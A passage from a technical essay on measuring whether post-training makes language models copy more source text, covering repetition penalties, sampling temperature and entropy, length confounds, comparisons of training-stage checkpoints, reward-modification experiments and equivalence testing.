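*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) compares DRY with the usual penalties and with a placebo that disturbs the model's choices as often as DRY does but doesn't check for repetition. Chen and Wang report that DRY roughly halved the loop rate in earlier large-scale tests. DRY often misses loops in lists and data records because its matches can't continue past a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. It also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points.

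A more basic flaw of DRY is that it can suppress the copying the study is meant to measure. After eight matching tokens the penalty is about 23, which makes the next matching token almost impossible. If the sampler's look-back includes the prompt, the model can hardly copy a 20-word sentence from the report, so the study will find little source copying however the model was trained.

Chen and Wang's alternative is better suited to this purpose. It penalises a token only if that token has already followed the same 24 tokens at least twice. A sentence that occurs once in the report can therefore appear once in the article without penalty, while a loop soon incurs a penalty that triples with each further repetition. When this rule was used without DRY's penalty for long matches, only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit, and accuracy on the mathematics problems matched the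 default sampler's. But models produced fewer new items when writing lists. The rule could also still suppress a long quotation that the report contains several times.

The main comparison is safest without a repetition penalty, counting each back-to-back loop once and reporting the loop rate separately. Scoring both the whole text and the text before each loop would show whether the conclusion depends on these choices.

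### Repetition after post-training

One study that seems to show more repetition after preference training doesn't measure loops. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared the original Llama 7B base model with versions that had supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They conclude that RLHF makes outputs longer and more repetitive, based on these scores:

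| Measure | Base | Supervised | Supervised, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of n-grams that are distinct | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Similarity in meaning between outputs | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Three-quarters of the fall in distinct n-grams had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Similarity in meaning rose at that stage, then fell slightly after RLHF. So even if we accept these figures without qualification, preference training accounts for only a small part of the change.

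The n-gram score probably doesn't measure repetition within an answer either. The base model's answers were very short. Asked about soil for cacti, it wrote "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus", which repeats no word. If its other answers were similar, a score calculated per answer would be close to 1, not 0.42. Xu and Zubiaga more likely pooled the answers, so the score also falls when separate answers share common words or phrases.

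Length also complicates the comparison, because common words such as "the" and "of" recur, so a longer text contains a smaller proportion of distinct words. The number of distinct words in English text grows roughly with the square root of its length. The supervised model's outputs were about three times as long as the base model's, which by that rule would lower a score of 0.42 to 0.42/√3, or 0.24, exactly the supervised model's score. The match is partly luck, since the rule is rough and applies to single words, and the paper doesn't specify which n-grams it counted. But length alone could account for much of the apparent repetition.

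Better evidence suggests that the effect of post-training depends on what the model learns from it. Pipis and colleagues found that several instruction-tuned models looped little. The OpenThinker models they tested were trained to reason by imitating the larger QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the small OpenThinker model looped in 30% of its answers and QwQ-32B in only 4%, so the small model can't simply have copied looping from QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect learning. Model size may also explain part of it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback that smaller models use more often when they are uncertain.

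Preference training can also reduce repetition when developers use it for that purpose. In *One Byte, One Token*, DPO reduced the share of outputs that repeated, stuttered or ran to the length limit from 11.9% to 7.7%. Two rounds of DPO after some additional fine-tuning reduced it to 0.2%. DPO also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 97.7% to 80.7%, though accuracy recovered to 92.7% when the additional fine-tuning came before DPO.

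A model can produce fewer loops and still have the underlying tendency to repeat. Welleck and colleagues trained their model to give lower probability to tokens that would repeat an earlier run, which reduced the share of repeated four-word runs under greedy decoding from 44.2% to 5.8%. Xu and colleagues found that in models trained this way, a sentence still became more probable each time it was repeated. They could reverse this only by training on artificially repeated sentences and penalising the repetition directly. Post-training could similarly make a model less likely to enter a loop without making it more likely to leave one.

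*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) offers some support for this. The test gave a model two random tokens, added the model's most likely next token, and repeated this step with only the last two tokens as context. The score was the share of 96 starts that ended with one token repeating forever. Vera Zúñiga cites a companion study in which instruction tuning greatly improved a model's ability to follow instructions but didn't change its category on this test. But nine extra tokens of context could change the category, so the result may not apply to articles.

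The same test shows that pretraining data don't fully determine the tendency to loop. Pythia-160M scored 0.432 and GPT-Neo-125M scored 0.052, although both are transformers of similar size trained on the Pile. But earlier experiments, which Vera Zúñiga also cites, had shown that models trained on more repetitive text produce more repetition.

Repetition may also take a different form after post-training. The early base models mostly repeated a word, phrase or sentence back to back. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes a "soft loop", in which a model continues a numbered list but gives the same answer for several entries. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that keep returning to the same argument in ways that n-gram repetition checks can miss. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* found that reports by AI research assistants can repeat a point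 in several sections with different wording.

None of these studies compares loop rates in a base model and its post-trained version on long articles under the same conditions. Such a comparison would need separate counts for back-to-back loops, sentences repeated verbatim elsewhere in the article, and points repeated in different words. An article about buses that repeats a complaint about underinvestment in four differently worded paragraphs would score zero on the first two counts.

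## Sampling settings and output length

Sampling settings can make a model start or stop looping without any change to its weights, and they also affect ordinary copying. Researchers often run the base and post-trained models at the same temperature and top-p so that the settings can't explain a difference between them. But post-trained models usually put more probability on fewer tokens, so their output is less random at the same settings.

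### How temperature changes copying

Suppose a base model has started to copy a sentence from the bus report. At each step, the token that continues the copy has a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative has 0.2. At a temperature of 1.0, the chance of copying ten more tokens is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

With two options, a temperature of T changes the odds as follows:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

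Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises 4:1 odds in favor of the copied token to about 7.2:1, without any change to the model. The token's probability rises from 0.8 to about 0.88, and the chance of copying ten such tokens in a row rises from about 11% to about 27%.

Now suppose the post-trained version gives the copied token a probability of 0.95:

| Chance of a ten-token copy | Base (0.8) | Post-trained (0.95) |
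|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 11% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 27% | 86% |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 11% | 100% |

A top-p of 0.9 doesn't affect the base model here, because its first choice has a probability below 0.9, so the program keeps both options. In the post-trained model, the same setting removes the only alternative, so copying becomes certain. The gap between the two models is 49, 59 or 89 percentage points depending on the settings, even though both models always use the same ones. Real text has more alternatives and less regular probabilities, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

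### How much randomness post-training removes

The usual measure of this randomness is entropy. For one step it is −Σ p · log p, summed over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when only one token is possible. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert the average entropy per token into a "branching factor":

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

This is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. In the example, it is 1.65 for the base model and 1.22 for the post-trained one.

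Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, on tasks that included news and stories. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times as high as the aligned models'. At the start of an output, the difference could be as large as 12 for a base model versus 1.2 for an aligned one. They also found higher branching factors in the base models of OLMo 2, where the gap was smallest overall.

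Some of the gap may come from the set-up. The aligned models received their prompts in a chat template, which can narrow the choice of opening words. Yang and colleagues also calculated entropy after top-p removed the unlikely tokens. In the example, this would widen the gap by lowering the post-trained model's branching factor from 1.22 to 1 while leaving the base model's at 1.65. If the base model had many unlikely options, top-p could narrow the gap instead.

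Other measurements show a change in the same direction but of a different size. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.175 for the Mistral 7B base model on 200 questions and 0.776 for Zephyr, a chat model built from it, which correspond to branching factors of roughly 3.2 and 2.2. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how models pick a number and found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models. The researchers computed the probabilities exactly instead of sampling answers, but choosing one number is very different from writing an article.

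The gap in branching factor between base and post-trained models also depends on the temperature. When Yang and colleagues sampled answers to science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.35 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 1.31 for the instruct version. They had also changed the task, so temperature may not be the only reason the gap nearly disappeared.

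On the same kind of questions, looser settings hurt base models more. Moving from a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 to a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p lowered accuracy as follows:

| Model | Stricter settings | Looser settings | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
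| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

Yang and colleagues summarise the effect on aligned models as under 10%, but that isn't true of the smaller instruct model. Researchers therefore can't assume that a post-trained model is insensitive to its settings.

### Settings and overlap with existing text

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the OLMo-7B base model at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, using the same three short tasks as in their main comparison and a fixed number of worked examples. The last row shows the instruct model at 1.0, the only temperature they report for it.

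| Temperature | Stories: unseen five-grams | Stories: quality | Poetry: unseen five-grams | Poetry: quality | Tool use: unseen five-grams | Tool use: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.743 | 0.355 | 0.237 | 0.502 | 0.409 |
| 0.75 | 0.321 | 0.786 | 0.352 | 0.368 | 0.509 | 0.454 |
| 1.0 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.413 | 0.394 | 0.520 | 0.458 |
| 1.5 | 0.478 | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.358 | 0.601 | 0.373 |
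| 2.0 | 0.549 | 0.284 | 0.547 | 0.307 | 0.697 | 0.287 |
| Instruct, 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.852 | 0.705 | 0.617 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

The share of unseen five-grams rises with temperature across almost the whole range, while quality peaks at 0.75 or 1.0 and then falls. Padmakumar and colleagues describe the rise in originality as steady, but the share of unseen four-grams fell slightly between 0.5 and 1.0 for both poetry and tool use.

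By interpolation between the rows of the sweep, the OLMo base model would reach the OLMo instruct model's share of unseen five-grams at a temperature of about 1.25 for both stories and tool use. A modest change in temperature would therefore hide the whole difference between the two models in those genres. For poetry, the base model did not reach the instruct model's share at any temperature in the sweep.

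By contrast, when Lu and colleagues tested top-p on ChatGPT, originality rose only slightly at higher values, and the rise wasn't significant. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is because an aligned model often has few plausible alternatives for top-p to remove.

However, the two tests also varied different settings, top-p for ChatGPT and temperature for OLMo's base model. Top-p can only remove options, so its loosest setting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas a temperature above 1 makes rare tokens more likely than they are under those probabilities. ChatGPT might have responded more to a change in temperature, and OLMo's base model less to a change in top-p. Neither study tried the same range of settings on a base model and its post-trained version.

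### Three ways to match the models

Sampling from both models with the same settings shows how reuse changes when one model replaces the other and everything else stays the same. Any copying caused by the post-trained model's sharper probabilities then counts as an effect of training, which is reasonable because training sharpened them. But the result applies only to those settings, and it doesn't show whether training made copied text in particular more likely or just sharpened the model's probabilities in general.

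Researchers can separate those two possibilities by adjusting one model's temperature until both models have the same average entropy per token, then checking whether one still copies more. In the two-option example, a temperature of about 0.47 would raise the base model's probability from 0.8 to 0.95. Both models would then complete the ten-token copy 60% of the time, so sharpness would explain the entire difference.

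*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) used this method to compare ways of fine-tuning a model. On about 281,000 token positions in held-out answers, one model had an average entropy of 0.906, against a target of 0.802. A search found that a temperature of 0.925 would close the gap. The paper applied this adjustment on top of the usual sampling temperatures, 0.6 for mathematics and 0.8 for code. Entropies that match exactly at a temperature of 1.0 may no longer match after a further temperature change, so a study of copying should match them at the settings it will use. It should also measure entropy on text that each model has written itself, because that text may take the model into contexts that held-out answers would not.

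Two models can have the same average branching factor and still differ in a way that matters for copying. Yang and colleagues describe two imaginary models that write two-token texts. One has two equally likely choices at each step, while the other has four at the first step and only one at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. Similarly, one model might have many likely choices only at the start of a sentence and then recite the rest, while another has a few likely choices for every word.

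Matching on entropy can also remove part of the effect under study. A model that has learned to copy will have lower entropy because copied text is predictable. Raising its temperature until its average entropy matches the other model's would break up some of the passages it would have copied.

The third method is to match quality, which shows how much text each model reuses when their articles are equally good. This is probably the most useful comparison for someone who needs a readable article, but a match may not exist. The base model's stories did not reach the instruct model's quality of 0.852 at any temperature in the OLMo sweep. To match them, the researcher would have to raise the instruct model's temperature until its stories got worse, and few people would use it that way. The result also depends on who judges quality. If the judges slightly prefer copied text, as Stiennon and colleagues'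 labellers sometimes did, equal ratings won't mean equally good writing.

Because each method addresses a different question, the best default is to run both models at several temperatures and plot reuse against quality. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) includes similar plots of coherence against diversity of meaning for news comments written by base and instruction-tuned Qwen models. The researchers also inspected the outputs by hand to find the temperature at which the text broke down. A study of copying could use the same approach but measure copied words instead of diversity.

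A curve shows whether a conclusion depends on the chosen temperature. If the post-trained model copies more than the base model at every level of quality that both can reach, a poor choice of temperature can't explain the difference. If the curves cross, which model copies more depends on the level of quality. The OLMo data allow only half of this test, because temperature was varied for the base model but not for the instruct model. For stories and tool use, the base model wrote more original text than the instruct model only at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, where its quality was much lower. For poetry, the instruct model scored higher on both originality and quality at every base-model temperature. The data don't show how the instruct model would do at other settings.

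Five temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 would probably be enough for articles, with top-p either off or fixed throughout. The plot should mark the settings where the base model often loops.

### Comparing outputs of different lengths

A longer output has more chances to contain a match. If each 100-word stretch independently has a 2% chance of containing a long copied passage, a 200-word text has a 4% chance of containing at least one and a 2,000-word text has a 33% chance. Post-trained models often write more, as they did in Xu and Zubiaga's study, so the number of outputs with at least one long match could rise after post-training even if the rate of copying per word stayed the same.

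Dividing by length corrects a count of matches, but it doesn't correct the longest match or the chance of finding at least one. For those, it is better to score the same number of words from every output, such as the first 1,000. Lu and colleagues did something similar, but they limited the models' texts in tokens and cut the human texts at the end of the sentence that passed 256 words, so the human texts were probably a little longer. Setting both limits in words would have avoided the mismatch.

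A fixed length limit works only if both models' articles would be about the same length without it. Otherwise, a 1,000-word limit could mean comparing a complete 1,000-word article with the first third of a 3,000-word one, which may be mostly introduction.

The budget also leaves out anything that happens later in the text. To fill this gap, the researcher divides each article into blocks of, say, 250 words and reports the share of copied words in each block.

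Reuse could plausibly increase or decrease over a long text. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually fell as an output continued, in both base and aligned models. When they replaced the start of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, so the decline seems to come from the model conditioning on its own text. With fewer plausible next tokens, a model may use more stock phrases or be less likely to stop copying once it has started.

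Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the reverse in base models. When the models continued Wikipedia passages and Reddit stories for up to 1,024 tokens, entropy per token rose as the text grew longer, whereas human text stayed about equally predictable. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulated errors, in which an odd word makes the next one harder to predict. Larger models did hardly any better on prose. The researchers estimate that cutting the error tenfold could take ten billion times as much data.

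Top-p may explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used it, and it removes the unlikely words that start the drift, while Cao and colleagues studied the models' unaltered probabilities. If so, a base model's later paragraphs could become incoherent and match little existing text without top-p, and become more repetitive with it. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning lowers entropy much as top-p does, and leaves it too low in the largest models. A temperature that matches two models over the first 200 words may therefore not match them by word 1,000. Neither study measured reuse, so we don't yet know whether copying rises late in a long article.

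### Outputs that stop early

A model can stop writing before it reaches the maximum length. Suppose two models each write 100 articles with a limit of 2,000 words. Both copy 10% of the first 1,000 words of an article and 20% of any words after that. The post-trained model always reaches the limit, but half of the base model's articles stop at 1,000 words.

| | Post-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Average share copied per article | 15% | 12.5% |
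| Words 1–1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Words 1,001–2,000 | 20% | 20% |

The averages suggest that post-training increased copying, but the scores by position show no difference between the models.

The measured rate of copying also depends on the denominator. If a model is asked for 2,000 words but writes 1,000, and 100 of those are copied, the rate is 10% of the actual length but 5% of the requested length. Dividing by the requested length counts the missing 1,000 words as original text. Yang and colleagues faced the same choice with entropy, since an output has no uncertainty left once it ends, and they divided by the actual length. In a separate comparison of reasoning models with models that answer directly, they measured both up to the same position. The reasoning models had lower branching factors even at the start, so longer answers could not fully explain the difference.

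Scores by position can be biased because only articles long enough to reach the later blocks contribute to them. If base-model articles that copy from the report tend to be longer, they will be overrepresented in those blocks. Researchers should report how many articles reach each block and compare the models only on reports for which both models' articles reach that block. They can also force a model to continue by blocking the end-of-text token, but the model may then summarize an article it had already finished, adding repetition caused by the experiment.

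## Telling the training stages apart

A post-trained model might copy more of the bus report than its base model does, even in a study that handles prompts, loops, sampling and length well. That increase doesn't prove that training rewarded copying, as is usually inferred, because other causes can produce it. The inferences from equal or lower copying have similar gaps.

### Other causes of each result

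Copying can increase without being rewarded, because the model may learn it from copied sentences in its supervised examples. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant doesn't show whether supervised training or preference training caused the increase.

The post-trained model may also make better use of the report. Suppose the base model's article includes 10 facts from the report and copies the wording of 4, while the post-trained model's article includes 25 facts and copies the wording of 10. The post-trained model copied more than twice as many passages, but both models copied the wording of 40% of the facts they used. Dividing the number of copied passages by the number of facts used shows whether a model has become more likely to copy or just uses more of its source.

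Corpus overlap can also rise because the model has settled on a few stock phrases.

Two training stages may have equal reuse rates because the changes between them cancel out, as partly happened in Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model. The model could also copy more from its prompt and less from memory.

A drop in reuse may come from safeguards against reciting books, but training unrelated to recitation can also disrupt memorised text. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small Google model on synthetic Python programs, and it memorised 319 of the passages they tested. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model that had not been trained on those programs. Only 43–47% of the 319 passages still counted as memorised afterwards, although they call this a majority in the abstract. Some of the other passages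 may have changed only slightly, because a completion had to be within about 10% of the original to count.

In a related test, a fine-tuned model reproduced made-up file paths from its training data in 54.8% of completions. Reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was strong, but cut it to 12.6% when the penalty was weak. The completions were only 64 tokens long, but they show that recitation can fall without anyone training the model not to recite.

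### Comparing checkpoints

If a developer releases a checkpoint after each stage, researchers can split the total change into parts:

final − base = (supervised − base) + (DPO − supervised) + (final − DPO)

Suppose the copied share of an article is 20% for the base model, 31% after supervised fine-tuning, 22% after DPO and 21% after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the base and final models gives an increase of one percentage point. The intermediate checkpoints show that supervised fine-tuning raised the share by 11 points, DPO lowered it by 9 and reinforcement learning lowered it by 1.

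Comparing models from successive training stages shows at which stage copying changed, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because each stage combines a method, a dataset and a starting model. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, found that the same preference training produced far more copying in an untuned model than in one that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* shows how much the data and the starting model can matter. It tests 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. The models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer, and their supervised examples came from two other reasoning models. Those in the Instruct line answer directly and learned from a wider mix of sources, including GPT-4. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Six more models,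 called RL-Zero, were trained directly from the base model using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for things like correct mathematics or working code.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that included news summaries and stories. The researchers measured how much the 16 answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

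| Line | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The figure of −38 for the Instruct line is the change from the base model, but the line's supervised training started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint. That checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and the Instruct training raised it to 62%. The stage therefore added 24 points rather than removing 38. Studies of copying could also misjudge a stage's effect if they don't check which model each checkpoint came from.

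The supervised examples also came from other companies' post-trained models, so if copying rises at this stage, the model could have learned it from the output of one of those models.

The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's diversity, but that doesn't show what preference training would do to a base model. Their rewards had little to do with prose, and their stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons.

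Diversity scores also don't measure how much a model copies, because they compare its outputs with each other and not with a source. A model that copies a different passage each time will score as diverse. On one set of news articles, the Instruct line's diversity score fell from 0.223 to 0.075 after DPO, so the 16 summaries of each article had become very similar in meaning. They could all have copied the article's opening or reworded the same main points. Counting the words that each summary shares with its article would show which happened.

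Answers that are similar in meaning don't necessarily share wording. On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied n-grams rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final one, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise may be due to repetition loops lowering the base model's score, since it was allowed to generate up to 32,768 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a loss of diversity as evidence of stock phrasing.

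In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through four training stages with a different measure. They gave a separate base model ten answers to the same prompt and calculated how improbable the last answer still was under that model, given the other nine. They multiplied this by a score for how plausible the answers were, so that gibberish wouldn't count as diverse.

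| Prompts | Base | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Most of the fall in verbatim reuse came at the supervised stage, but the prompt format also changed there, from plain prompts for the base model to chat templates for the other three. Running both formats on every checkpoint, as in the two-by-two design described earlier, would separate the effect of training from the effect of the format. The format stayed the same in the later stages, where reuse fell modestly after DPO and hardly at all after reinforcement learning.

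Repeated wording lowers this score, so it tracks reuse somewhat more closely than a comparison of meanings does. But repeated subjects and ideas lower it too, and the answers were at most 100 tokens long. For research on copying, the two diversity studies mainly help in choosing which checkpoints to compare.

### Rewards that amplify a habit from pretraining

Comparing checkpoints won't always show whether a habit came from pretraining or from a later reward, because the reward can make a habit learned in pretraining more common. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text, including up to three collections of solved problems, each with its own format. In one collection, TinyGSM, the solutions are short Python programs that repeat the question word for word in a comment. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning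 on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats soon wrote almost only TinyGSM programs. When the researchers pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, reinforcement learning made its answers more closely follow the collection's conventions, one of which is copying the question. Although the reward depended only on the final answer, it favoured a style that copies the prompt.

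Training rewarded outputs that contained copied text, but the reward didn't depend on the copying, and the model had already learned to copy the question in pretraining. A comparison of checkpoints would show more copying after reinforcement learning, which could easily lead researchers to conclude that the reward had taught the model to copy.

Another result weakens the mathematical argument behind the usual inference. In ideal training, the odds of a copied draft over a fresh one rise only if the copied draft earns more reward. By the same logic, a model rewarded for correct answers should use its more accurate format more often. This usually happened in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. But when they doubled the amount of another collection in the pretraining data, the model switched almost entirely to that collection's format and its overall accuracy fell, even though its answers in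 the TinyGSM format had been more accurate at the start.

The model may have used the two formats for different questions, so comparing their average accuracies is imperfect. Still, real training seems able to spread a habit that didn't earn more reward. Something similar may have happened with GPT-2, whose odds of copying rose by more than a reward for accuracy alone could explain.

The favoured format also depended on the size of the model. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on the same three collections, moved towards solutions in ordinary language, even though these were the least common at the start. A small model's copying habits therefore may not carry over to a large one. The outputs were also short answers to mathematics problems, where copying the question is harmless.

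### Text that comes from the post-training data

Post-training also gives a model new text to memorise. How much it memorises seems to depend on whether it trains on the text directly. Pappu and colleagues' model memorised 17.6% of the test passages when they fine-tuned it on the synthetic Python programs, but 0.9% when they used them only to train the reward model. This makes sense because the reward model passes on a score, not the text.

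They also tried a method similar to DPO, which trains directly on the preferred examples. Two of Google's Gemma models memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the passages this way. The gap between these results and those of the reward-model experiment is large, though the two experiments used different models. The researchers left out passages that resembled the prompt or that a model without this training could produce, so copying from the prompt and lucky guesses are unlikely explanations.

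An increase in corpus overlap after DPO could come from memorised answers in the preference data, even if the training didn't reward copying in general. To check for this, researchers need to search the preference data separately from the pretraining data.

Exact matching may miss much of this reuse. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100,000 outputs from OLMo 2 13B with the model's post-training data. Hardly any passed a strict test of similarity in spelling, but many were very close in meaning, and the researchers estimate that string matching undercounts the reproduced data at least tenfold. One output repeated a mathematics question and most of its solution but failed the test because four of the five answer options were different. Counting shared n-grams would have caught more of this example, since the question was unchanged.

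Barbero and colleagues also studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained from a Qwen base model using reinforcement learning. It reproduced some of its training questions verbatim, which is surprising because reinforcement learning doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. Such reproduction may be uncommon, since in Pappu and colleagues' main test, the model they tested memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues designed their set-up to bring out training data, so their results don't show how often ordinary articles contain it.

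A model that reproduces a fine-tuning example may have learned the text before fine-tuning. Barbero and colleagues found that examples were much more likely to reappear if the earlier training data contained similar ones. Searching for the same passage in the base model's outputs would help show when the model learned it.

### An experiment that changes the reward

The strongest test for an incentive is to change the reward and keep everything else the same. One way is to subtract an amount that depends on copying:

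adjusted reward = r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

Here r is the ordinary reward for draft y, c is the share of the draft's words copied from the source, and λ sets the size of the deduction. With λ at 0, the reward is unchanged. Suppose that, among drafts based on the same report, each extra 10 percentage points of copying is associated with 0.2 more reward. Setting λ to 2 cancels this advantage, and setting it to 4 makes drafts with more copying earn less.

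The experiment could work like this:

1. Start every run from the same supervised checkpoint, and use the same training prompts, number of steps and penalty for drifting from that checkpoint.
2. Train four versions: one with the ordinary reward, one with the neutral reward, one with the reversed reward and one with random scores.
3. Have all four versions and the starting checkpoint write 2,000-word articles from reports that weren't used in training, with identical prompts and sampling settings.
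4. Measure source copying, corpus overlap, self-repetition and factual errors separately.
5. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds, because two runs with the same reward can turn out differently.

The most important comparison is between the ordinary and neutral rewards. If copying rises with the ordinary reward but not with the neutral one, the extra reward for copied drafts probably caused the rise. If it rises equally with both, something else, such as better use of the source, is the more likely cause. The version with random scores shows how much copying changes just because training has disturbed the model.

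If copying falls under the reversed reward, training can reduce it, but post-training may not have caused it, since a penalty could also suppress a habit that came from pretraining.

To keep the reward neutral, the researchers would need to recalculate λ during training, because the relation between copying and reward can change as the model's drafts change. Copied drafts may also earn higher rewards because they are accurate, in which case the deduction removes some of the credit for accuracy too. The researchers could test whether judges favor copying itself by calculating λ from drafts with the same number of factual errors.

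Earlier studies have run parts of this experiment. Pham and colleagues varied whether copied sentences earned credit, and models copied more when they did, but the answers were short. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* compares a model trained to prefer answers that copy heavily with one trained without those answers. The model trained to copy was more accurate on all three of the paper's datasets, which is a reason a developer might reward copying on purpose.

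*ParaPO* (2025) trains in the opposite direction. It uses DPO to make a model prefer paraphrases of passages it has memorised from its pretraining data over the passages themselves. This targets overlap with the pretraining corpus. A version for source copying could pair sentences copied from a report with accurate paraphrases of them.

### Testing whether two rates are equal

A small study can miss a large difference between two models, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that both copy equally or that the copying comes from pretraining. Suppose both models write articles from 20 reports, and the post-trained model copies 3 percentage points more on average, with a standard error of 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 11 points. The difference isn't significant, but an increase of 11 points would also fit the data.

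An equivalence test asks whether the difference is small enough not to matter. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose a margin δ, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. A margin of 2 percentage points, for example, is 40 words in a 2,000-word article, or about two sentences. They then test whether the true difference is above −δ and whether it is below δ. With d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, a large study passes at the usual 5% level if both of these hold:

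(d + δ) / SE > 1.645

(d − δ) / SE < −1.645

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −δ and δ. The study with 20 reports couldn't pass even if it had observed no difference, because the margin divided by the standard error is only 2/4, or 0.5. With 500 reports and the same variation between them, the standard error would fall to about 0.8. If the observed difference were 0.5 points, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.8, and the models would count as equivalent.

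A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With a difference of 1 point and a standard error of 0.3, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. Copying has almost certainly increased, but by less than the margin.

The calculation should treat each report as one observation and use the difference between the two models' articles on it. Treating every sentence as a separate observation would make the result look more certain than it is, because sentences in the same article aren't independent. Researchers would also need a separate test for each training stage and each kind of reuse, because changes could cancel out in a single overall test.

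### Which models researchers can study

Of the models in the studies above, the Olmo models are best suited to this work. Olmo 3 has public data and checkpoints for every post-training stage, including the models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. OLMo 2 7B has base, supervised, DPO and final versions, so researchers could repeat a result on an earlier generation.

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 have public base and instruct versions, so researchers can compare the versions but can't fully separate the stages of the developer's training. Zhao and colleagues point out that the models' pretraining data isn't public either, so researchers can't check whether a habit that seems to come from post-training was already common in that data. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a partial solution for Qwen, because its reinforcement learning data is public and it started directly from the base model.

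OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release base versions or intermediate checkpoints of their flagship assistants. Outsiders can measure how much these assistants copy and whether instructions reduce the copying, but they can't tell which training stage is responsible. Experiments on Olmo can show how a given kind of training affects Olmo, but a commercial assistant may have had different examples, rewards and safeguards.
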